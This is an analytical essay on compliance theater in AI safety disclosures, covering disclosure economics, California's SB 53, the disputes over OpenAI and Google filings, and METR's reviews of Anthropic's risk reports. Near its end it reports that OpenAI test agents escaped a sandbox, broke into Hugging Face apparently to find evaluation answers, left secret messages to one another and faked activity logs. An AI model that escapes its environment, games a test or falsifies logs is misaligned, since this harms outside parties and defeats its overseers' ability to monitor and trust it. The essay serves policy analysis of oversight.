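# Compliance theater and boilerplate in AI safety disclosures

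## What compliance theater is and how it arises

Compliance theater is activity that satisfies the form of a rule without serving its purpose. The term applies to all kinds of regulation, but it fits especially well where a rule produces only a document. Governments increasingly impose disclosure mandates, which require companies that build or use artificial intelligence to publish safety information or report it to an authority. Depending on the law, a company must produce an account of how it limits severe risks, test results for a new model, an audit of hiring software for bias, or a report on an accident. It can file all of these on time and still tell readers almost nothing new. Such filings often contain boilerplate, which is standard text that could appear unchanged in many organisations' filings and so reveals little about any one of them.

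California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and applies to developers of the most capable models. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a Stanford Law School essay on the act, objects that developers only have to describe what they do, not prove that it prevents the relevant harms. A description can still be useful if it is specific enough for outsiders to hold the company to it.

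A document can be uninformative without being theater. A developer's report might give no result for a test of whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and there are several possible reasons. If the law required the result and the developer ignored the requirement, the omission is a plain breach. If the law asked only for a summary of testing and the developer wrote that its testing was thorough, the report is empty compliance, and a regulator may have no violation to fine. The developer may also have given the result to the state but kept it from the public because the details would help an attacker. This is lawful secrecy, and it may serve the rule's purpose very well. Or the developer may have run the test and honestly been unable to tell what the result meant. A report that admits this is informative even though it gives no answer.

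To an outside reader, all four can look like the same vague paragraph. Only empty compliance is compliance theater, and the four need different remedies. Heavier fines do little to fix a vague rule. If a regulator demands firm numbers from an uncertain developer, the developer will supply them, but they may be worthless.

### Why silence ought to give a bad company away

There is a respectable argument that none of this should need a law. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a salesman whose chart shows a low lifetime cost for one furnace. A wary buyer will wonder what the salesman left off the chart. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed a theory from that wariness, now known as the unravelling result. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) explains the result and its weak points.

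Suppose five companies each sell a medical chatbot. A buyer who knew how safe each one was would value them at $20, $40, $60, $80 and $100. Each company knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all five keep quiet, buyers cannot tell them apart and pay the average, $60. The $100 company does better by publishing its proof. The remaining four are now worth $50 on average, so the $80 company publishes too. The average falls to $40, so the $60 company publishes, and then to $30, so the $40 company does the same. Only the $20 company stays silent, and buyers can infer what its chatbot is worth. By this reasoning, a disclosure mandate is a needless expense.

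Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind the result, several of them strong. The most important one for AI is that buyers can verify what sellers disclose. If buyers cannot check the figures, all five companies can print "$100" and the price goes back to $60. Much safety writing is hard to check in the same way, since the worst developer can write "we test our models rigorously" as easily as the best.

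Proof may also exist but be expensive, because it requires outside testers or exposes trade secrets. If it costs $15, the top three companies still publish. The $40 company would keep only $25 after paying for proof, so it does better by staying silent like the worst company, since buyers pay $30 for either.

Exemptions do more damage. If proof is free again, but the market also includes five exempt companies that have the same spread of quality and publish nothing, the covered companies with products worth $60 or more still disclose. Buyers cannot tell the other two covered companies from the exempt ones, so they pay about $51 for any product without a disclosure. The worst covered product then sells for more than two and a half times its worth, even though no company has broken a rule. When outsiders cannot tell whether a missing disclosure is a breach or a lawful exemption, it is a case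 of null compliance, a problem also seen in New York City's bias audits of hiring software.

The argument also depends on readers being sceptical of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a simple game in which a sender held private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence when they lacked repeated feedback on their guesses. This result comes from a laboratory, but readers of AI safety documents are probably worse placed than the players, because the severe harms at issue are rare and readers hardly ever get feedback on them.

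A mandate forces the companies it covers to disclose something, but it does not make their claims checkable, and a company can comply with a long document that contains no useful information. A mandate may even lead companies to find out less. Dranove and Jin describe models in which a duty to publish all findings gives a firm reason to look for fewer of them. For example, a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects. An AI developer would have the same reason to skip a test that could produce worrying results.

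### How paper and practice come apart

Sociologists have an explanation for empty disclosures that is less sinister than concealment and probably covers more cases. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. These structures bring trust, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work. But the expected rules are too general to fit the particular work well, and close inspection would expose the mismatch. Organisations therefore keep the formal structures but let the work proceed independently of them. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between an organisation's formal policies and its practice "decoupling".

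They also described how managers maintain the gap by making goals vague, keeping performance data out of sight and turning inspection into ceremony. In their example, hospitals commit to treating patients rather than curing them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Accreditors and government agencies go along with this because accepting credentials at face value is more stable than checking. The tendency is strongest where outsiders find the output hard to judge, as with schools and research units. AI safety looks like an extreme case, because a year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety policy worked.

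Meyer and Rowan did not consider this fraud. Staff in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to get good results, and the two sociologists declined to say whether the arrangement does harm overall. Compliance theater can therefore arise without anyone acting in bad faith.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied how courts treat such structures in American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded with grievance procedures, equal-opportunity offices and written policies. Some of these worked, but others were symbolic compliance, meaning structures that signal attention to the law but change little, such as an office with no authority over managers. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, analysed 1,024 federal opinions from 1965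 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated. They named this process legal endogeneity, in which regulated organisations work out what compliance looks like and courts then adopt that version as the meaning of the law.

Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, ran regressions on 989 opinions from the same data. For each structure that a judge relied on without examining whether it worked, the employee's odds of even a partial victory were about two-thirds lower. When a judge examined a structure and found it adequate, the odds were about 70 percent lower, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as an approved one. Judges relied on nearly twice as many structures without examining them as they examined and approved.

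Written opinions cannot show whether the policy influenced the judge's ruling or was cited to justify a ruling the judge had already made. Krieger and colleagues respond that the pattern held when comparing opinions by the same judge, and that it held in employers' motions for summary judgment, where the law forbids judges to draw inferences against the employee. These findings make after-the-fact justification a less likely explanation, but they don't fully rule it out.

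*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of Edelman's later book, asks when symbolic structures might be effective. Earlier research cited by Krieger and colleagues offers part of an answer. Agreements with goals and timetables, for which employers had to answer to a federal office, raised the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations had little effect.

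The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in the 1990s that auditing had spread from company accounts into hospitals, universities and government, and that much of it had become ritual. A ritual auditor confirms that a control system exists and leaves a paper trail, but seldom looks at the work the system is meant to control, so organisations learn to produce good trails. Critics asked how such effects persist and change, and Power (2024) responded in *Twenty-five years of the audit society* with a model in which the audit trail helps to form the organisation that keeps it. The thesis is more an interpretation than a measured finding, but it explains why verification should be defined strictly, as a check by someone who did not write the disclosure and can see the underlying evidence. A ritual audit meets only the first of these conditions.

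### Five routes to an empty filing

An organisation can end up with a filing without substance in several ways. All of them may be lawful, and most have a decent justification.

The largest loophole is a narrow reading of scope. Many rules give the regulated organisation scope discretion, the power to judge for itself whether a duty applies to it. If a law covers software that plays a "substantial" part in a decision, the company using the software decides what counts as substantial. It can conclude that the duty doesn't apply and disclose nothing.

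High reporting thresholds similarly limit what companies disclose about events. A reporting threshold is the level of harm or risk at which a company must report an event to the authority. If the threshold is deaths or enormous losses, near misses stay in the company's files, even though they are far more common and often have the same causes. A very low threshold would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. When the threshold is high and the public register is empty, readers can't tell whether nothing happened or whether what happened fell below the threshold.

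General wording is the easiest way to meet a disclosure requirement and the hardest to punish. A company can address every heading the law lists in sentences that no event could contradict. Lawyers have a legitimate reason to prefer such sentences, since a precise promise is easier to break.

When a company redacts a disclosure, the information exists but the public does not see it. Companies mark passages as confidential business information, which is material they ask an authority to withhold because its release would harm them commercially. Sometimes the marked passage is the one that matters, as with the narratives in some reports of crashes involving automated cars.

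The last route is selective or late data. A developer reports only the tests on which its model did well, or publishes the full results weeks after customers have started using it. Every figure may still be true. Selection can also affect the work being reported. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that published report cards encouraged some hospitals to avoid the sickest patients, which improves a hospital's score without improving anyone's health.

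### One incident in three versions

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A company sells an AI agent that manages hospital appointments, and something goes wrong. Its report might read:

> On 3 March 2026 an agent running on our K-4 model cancelled 412 outpatient appointments at Fernhill Hospital. It mistook a test instruction for a real one. The permission check that blocks bulk cancellations had been off since 27 February, when an engineer disabled it for maintenance. Our alarms did not sound, and a patient phoned the hospital at 9:40. On 4 March we switched the check back on, and a staff member must now approve any batch of more than 20.

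Or it might read:

> Earlier this year we became aware of an issue in which one of our models behaved unexpectedly in a customer's environment. The impact was limited. We acted quickly and have strengthened our safeguards in line with industry best practice. Safety remains our highest priority.

Or the company files the first version with the regulator, and the public sees this:

> On 3 March 2026 an agent running on our ████ model cancelled ████ outpatient appointments at ████. ████████████. On 4 March we ████████, and a staff member must now approve ████████.

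| What a reader might check | Specific | Vague | Redacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | Yes, against the hospital's logs | No | The date, but not the place |
| How many patients it affected | Yes, the hospital can confirm 412 | No; "limited" fits 4 or 4,000 | Only the regulator can |
| What failed | Yes, a named check, off for five days | No | Only the regulator can |
| Whether the company's alarms worked | Yes, they did not | No | Only the regulator can |
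| Whether the repair is real | Yes, by submitting a batch of 21 | No | Barely; staff now approve something |

The specific version could still be false, but the hospital, the patient or the engineer could show that it was, and the company knows this when it writes. A member of the public learns nearly as little from the redacted version as from the vague one. But an official who has the full text of the redacted version can act on it, compare it with other reports and release it later, while a vague version leaves the official without the facts too.

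### The quarrel over mandated disclosure

Scholars disagree about whether disclosure mandates are worth repairing. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider surveyed mandates in consumer credit, medical consent, contract terms and explanations of constitutional rights, and concluded that they mostly fail to inform people or improve their decisions. They blame the politics behind the mandates, the weak incentives of the organisations that must carry them out and, above all, ordinary people's limited ability to use complicated facts. Mandates can also hurt the people they are meant to help, they argue. Their summary of their 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*, says, "If disclosure could work, it would be working now." They think better formatting will not help because able people have already tried every format. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated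 Disclosure* (2015), they propose that policymakers decide which problems need a real regulatory response and then work out what would help.

*The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) compared eight disclosure systems, including financial reporting, nutrition labels and workplace hazard warnings. In the most effective ones, users considered the information in decisions they were already making, and disclosers watched how users reacted and changed what they did in response. Restaurant hygiene grades have both features, since diners see the grade as they decide whether to go in and owners notice when a poor one turns customers away.

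The two camps disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest, because a long form that a tired borrower signs unread also fails the embeddedness test. They disagree more about how far the failures generalise. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* accuses Ben-Shahar and Schneider of overreaching and of ignoring the many situations in which disclosure does seem to work. The legal scholar Richard Craswell, in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures, and How Not to Judge Their Success*, objects to the standard used to judge disclosure. He distinguishes static disclosures, which aim to help people choose among the products now on sale, from dynamic ones, which aim to push sellers into making better products and can succeed even if most customers never read them.

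Very few members of the public will read an AI developer's safety framework, and Ben-Shahar and Schneider would be right to expect nothing from it as consumer advice. Its likely readers are regulators, researchers, journalists, corporate customers and the developer's own staff. Complexity is a smaller obstacle for them than text that contains nothing they can check, so the objection about weak incentives applies to AI much better than the objection about confused consumers.

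Another essay in The Regulatory Review accepts that disclosure fails but calls it a symptom, a fig leaf for a society that has not effectively regulated its markets. Better drafting would not fix this. A legislature can pass a disclosure law because it could not agree on a safety standard, and even a specific, accurate and timely report may then describe a risk that no one has the power to stop.

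## Safety frameworks and model reports under California's frontier AI law

Large AI companies were publishing safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them to. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve developers that have one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Until the law took effect on 1 January 2026, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment but no fine. The largest developers must now publish a framework and follow it, but they still decide most of what goes into it.

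Before SB 53, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a stronger 2024 bill aimed at the same kind of models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for a different approach. SB 53 followed from their report, and an analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

### Who has to publish, and what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The law places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These numerical tests leave little room for discretion, although outsiders can rarely confirm how much computing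 a company used.

The act is about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

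A large developer's frontier AI framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to recognise dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using its models internally. This wording means a company must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the act does not oblige it to hire an assessor. The act also does not set a threshold or name a test that every developer must run.

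Frontier developers must also publish a second document, the transparency report, by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and any other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a system card. The act does not specify how detailed the summaries must be.

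Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Frontier developers also report critical safety incidents to the office. The act exempts both kinds of report from public-records requests.

A developer may redact its public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore at least learn that something is missing, and an investigator could ask for the full text later.

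A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The same penalty applies to materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

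### The price of a precise promise

These rules let a developer influence how easily it can be fined through the wording of its framework. Suppose one company writes that it will not release a model scoring above 20 on a certain test, and another writes that it weighs test results holistically before release. If both release a model that scores 25, the first has broken its framework, while the second has probably followed its own. An outsider would need records of the second company's meetings to argue otherwise.

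In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher relays an account from the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, of a similar case before the law took effect. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI published a framework with an unusually firm rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Outsiders could see the conflict because xAI had published a numerical threshold.

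A precise, binding rule about what a company must do after a dangerous test result also gives the company a reason to interpret the result favorably. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said that its binding commitments created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result.

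The act places some limits on boilerplate. A framework must cover all ten subjects to comply. A developer can change a precise promise it no longer wants to keep, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Amending a framework is easy, but it leaves a public record, which a developer can avoid by making a promise too vague to need amending.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

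The first public test of the law came in February 2026, when the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026) reported both sides in the Fortune article *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, the first of its models to reach that level. Midas said this rating required OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving its operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

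OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards were needed only where high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown that ability. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a statement in the model's safety report was meant to clarify it.

This defence has two weak points. OpenAI published the clarification with the model instead of amending the framework first. It also relied on a condition it cannot measure well. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and used proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Midas pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous, and Gallagher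 reports that the commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same view. Gallagher adds that OpenAI conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

None of these readers had the authority to settle the matter. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The act's good-faith exception would not obviously help OpenAI, since it covers misleading statements, not failure to follow the framework. The clause's ambiguity helps more directly, because if the clause can be read as OpenAI reads it, the company may not have failed to follow the framework.

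### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it identifies as its framework under SB 53. The document covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines risk tiers from 1 to 3 for each of these except manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory.

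Midas complained again in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI had instead assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. But Midas said the older framework does not assess loss of control. The omission was conspicuous because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment.

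Whether this was a violation depends on what OpenAI had promised, and some of its wording is much firmer than the rest.

| Wording in OpenAI's framework | What would break the promise |
|---|---|
| "We estimate systemic risks where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers" | Hard to say, since OpenAI judges what is practicable |
| "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category" | A release decision made without the review, which only insiders would see |
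| "We also publish details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" | A launch with no such details published anywhere |
| "We may solicit and obtain input from external experts" | Nothing |
| Material changes published with reasons within 30 days | A missed deadline, which anyone could notice |

OpenAI never explicitly says that it will publish a tier for each model, so the complaint is weaker on that point than the headline suggests. The 30-day promise is the easiest to check, but the act already imposes that deadline.

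The missing loss-of-control assessment is harder to explain. OpenAI writes in its framework, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, the act required a summary of the assessment and its results by launch day. Otherwise, OpenAI seems to have departed from its framework. Its best reply might be that other published tests covered the same risk, and a court would then have to decide whether they did.

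The company told Forlini that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulatory requirements. That description does not fully match the statute, which makes the newer document an enforceable set of commitments. Fortune's two articles report no official finding on either complaint.

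Google has faced a dispute similar to OpenAI's. It had committed to running new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. According to Gallagher, Google first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then that it had conducted additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Midas to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Under SB 53, a "substantially modified" model needs a new report, and each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

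### How the frameworks changed once they could bind

Anthropic separated its voluntary commitments from its legal ones before the act took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had consisted of if-then commitments to put a given safeguard in place or pause if a model reached a given capability. For SB 53 it wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner and says it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a similar criticism from Calvin that the framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments.

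In February 2026, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of the voluntary policy and dropped the commitment to pause when it could not meet its safety thresholds. SB 53 doesn't explain this change well, because if the compliance document was the enforceable one, the voluntary policy was already shielded from most of the act's penalties. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave competition as the reason, saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while rivals were "blazing ahead". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, has defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He also pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed.

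OpenAI's change of documents had more mixed effects. OpenAI says the binding framework applies relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations. The new document is broader because it adds loss of control, and it describes the capabilities at each tier in some detail. A tier 2 model, for example, can reliably complete complex software projects and slip hidden flaws past expert reviewers. The document is less specific about what happens when a model reaches a tier. Forlini reported that each tier comes with its own safeguards, but in the published text OpenAI attaches none to the tiers and promises "appropriate safety mitigations" tailored to the model. The document that OpenAI now names as its SB 53 framework therefore lacks the kind of clause behind the February complaint, in which a rating triggers a particular safeguard. A prosecutor could still argue that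 the older framework counts, because OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices.

At both companies, the document written for the law commits the developer to less after a bad test result than an earlier voluntary document did. This is what one would expect given the incentive, but the comparison cannot isolate the effect of SB 53, because it covers only two companies and the EU's rules and commercial pressure arrived at about the same time. The voluntary policies still matter legally, since a developer that falsely claimed to follow one could be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

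### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk reports

Under its revised voluntary policy, Anthropic publishes long risk reports that go well beyond the summaries SB 53 requires. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, which critics can challenge one at a time. One claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also lists ways the case could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found alarming admissions in Anthropic's report that the company had no duty to make, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that had directly trained on misaligned behaviour.

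*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) gives METR's view of that section after reading Anthropic's internal text, which included material redacted from the public version. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They credited this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples withheld from the public also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

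Jurkovic and colleagues acknowledged the limits of their review, which was a partial check by the strict definition of verification. They worked only from the internal report, so they saw Anthropic's full argument but not the underlying records. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments, and none of the changes altered a conclusion.

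The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools and systems as its own risk team has, along with company hardware and desks. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, but it can redact non-public information.

That right mattered in November, when METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which could lead to rapid and poorly controlled progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about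 risk, say whether they depended on redacted material and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers cannot check the reasoning, but they know what kinds of evidence are missing and that someone outside the company has examined it.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on the same access. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It disagreed on a narrower point, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR could dispute this only because Anthropic's policy had set a written threshold instead of just promising to monitor the situation.

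Earlier reviews suggest that outside scrutiny can improve the documents. In a review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) had access to five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR (2026) judged that another section, on the risk of models automating research, did not adequately support its conclusion. It then updated its review in anticipation of Anthropic's revisions, which it expected to appear in the public text. SB 53 required none of this work. The law only requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that involved none could comply by saying so.

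### Can California verify what it trusts?

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of the law. It argues that AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave society exposed, and that SB 53 responds to this dilemma by producing evidence for future policy. The state trusts companies, which hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies then verify the companies' claims.

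Gallagher accepts that California had political reasons to build on what companies were already doing, but sees three gaps in the law. Minimum standards for the contents of a framework are weak or missing, no independent body checks whether a company followed its framework, and nothing stops a company from weakening it. A fine of $1 million is also trivial for a company like OpenAI, valued at $730 billion. Gallagher thinks auditors alone would not solve the problem, because Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, which Midas believes Anthropic designed to be easy to pass. Financial reporting offers a possible model, since a separate board writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees that board.

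The text of the act better supports the critics' argument about verification. The state receives summaries and incident reports, the attorney general can sue, and employees who work on catastrophic risk are protected if they report violations. These tools can expose a lie, especially if an insider reports it. But the act does not require routine inspections or give outside evaluators a right of entry. Ziosi and colleagues partly concede this when they write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also treat the proper level of detail in a framework as still open for the state to decide, though the act does not expressly authorize any agency to set a minimum.

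The critics' case is weaker if it assumes that auditors could start work now. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet advanced enough for the verification people are discussing. Companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that could be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. METR's experience supports this. Even with access to much of the redacted evidence about research acceleration, METR found several plausible interpretations of it, and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who served on the Carnegie report's advisory group and has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the lack of prescriptive standards is a strength while the technology changes so quickly.

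That argument justifies letting developers choose their own tests. It is a weaker reason to let them omit which tests they ran, what score would have stopped a release, and who made the decision. A company can state these plainly even when the science is poor, and revise them as the science improves.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Other governments have copied SB 53's basic design and much of the problem with it. When SB 53 became law, New York's legislature had already passed a similar bill, which was awaiting a decision (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). That bill became the RAISE Act, which also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. By November 2026, Ziosi and co-authors had named New York and Illinois as states with frameworks inspired by California's.

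The European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and companies can sign a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. OpenAI uses one public document for both California and Europe, but in Europe that document is only a summary of a fuller safety and security framework. Its European commitments are also somewhat more demanding. If OpenAI has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, it will reassess the risks and update the model's report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it will consider an update every six months. If it finds that it has not followed the framework, it will draw up a plan to correct this. Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations* put the start of European enforcement at roughly ten weeks after 28 May 2026,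 or early August.

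## The Hugging Face attack and the definition of a reportable AI incident

SB 53's incident-reporting rule is more exact than its rules on frameworks, and it faced its first serious test in July 2026. While OpenAI was internally evaluating how well its models could hack, AI agents running on those models escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the open internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the evaluation. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, so that it could measure their full ability. Hugging Face detected and shut down the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

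OpenAI then disclosed its role publicly, but SB 53 did not require it to tell the state. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports, said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Lawmakers wrote SB 53 with cyberattacks and loss of control in mind, yet it did not cover an attack by about 700 uncontrolled agents.

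### Four kinds of critical safety incident

The California Legislature defined four kinds of critical safety incident, and an event has to fit only one of them to be reportable.

One kind of reportable incident is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or theft of those weights, that results in death or bodily injury. Weights are the numbers set during training, and someone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Neither KQED nor Mission Local describes stolen frontier weights or an injured person in the Hugging Face attack. The injury requirement makes this category oddly narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California, the developer would not have to report it under this heading unless the theft led to death or injury.

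Another kind of reportable incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The attack involved conduct the act covers, since models that had escaped their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without supervision. But the harm must also meet the act's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Stolen data could count towards the $1 billion because the act covers intangible property, but a fall in a company's share value could not. Nothing in the reported facts suggests losses anywhere near that amount.

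The act also covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but they injured nobody.

The remaining category applies when a frontier model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It requires no injury, but the deception must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

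The state's conclusion is less obvious here. Mission Local, citing METR's independent report on the attack, says the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks a lot like deceiving the people who monitor it. The law excludes only evaluations designed to draw out deception of the developer, and only for this category of incident. OpenAI designed its test to draw out hacking, so the exclusion may well not apply, although KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

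The remaining question is catastrophic risk, which the act gives no way to measure in this context. OpenAI could argue that agents trying to raise a test score pose little risk of killing 50 people. A critic could answer that models that coordinate in secret, hide what they did and break into another company are a good example of catastrophic risk. Snow also testified before METR published its findings in late August, so the state may have reached its view without the evidence about the logs, unless OpenAI had shared it privately. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether the deception in this incident was serious enough to qualify.

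### What the state would have received

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. Both deadlines are counted from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has more time after an incident to report it.

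The report can be brief. It gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer can amend it later. Members of the public can file reports too, but the office is only required to review those from developers.

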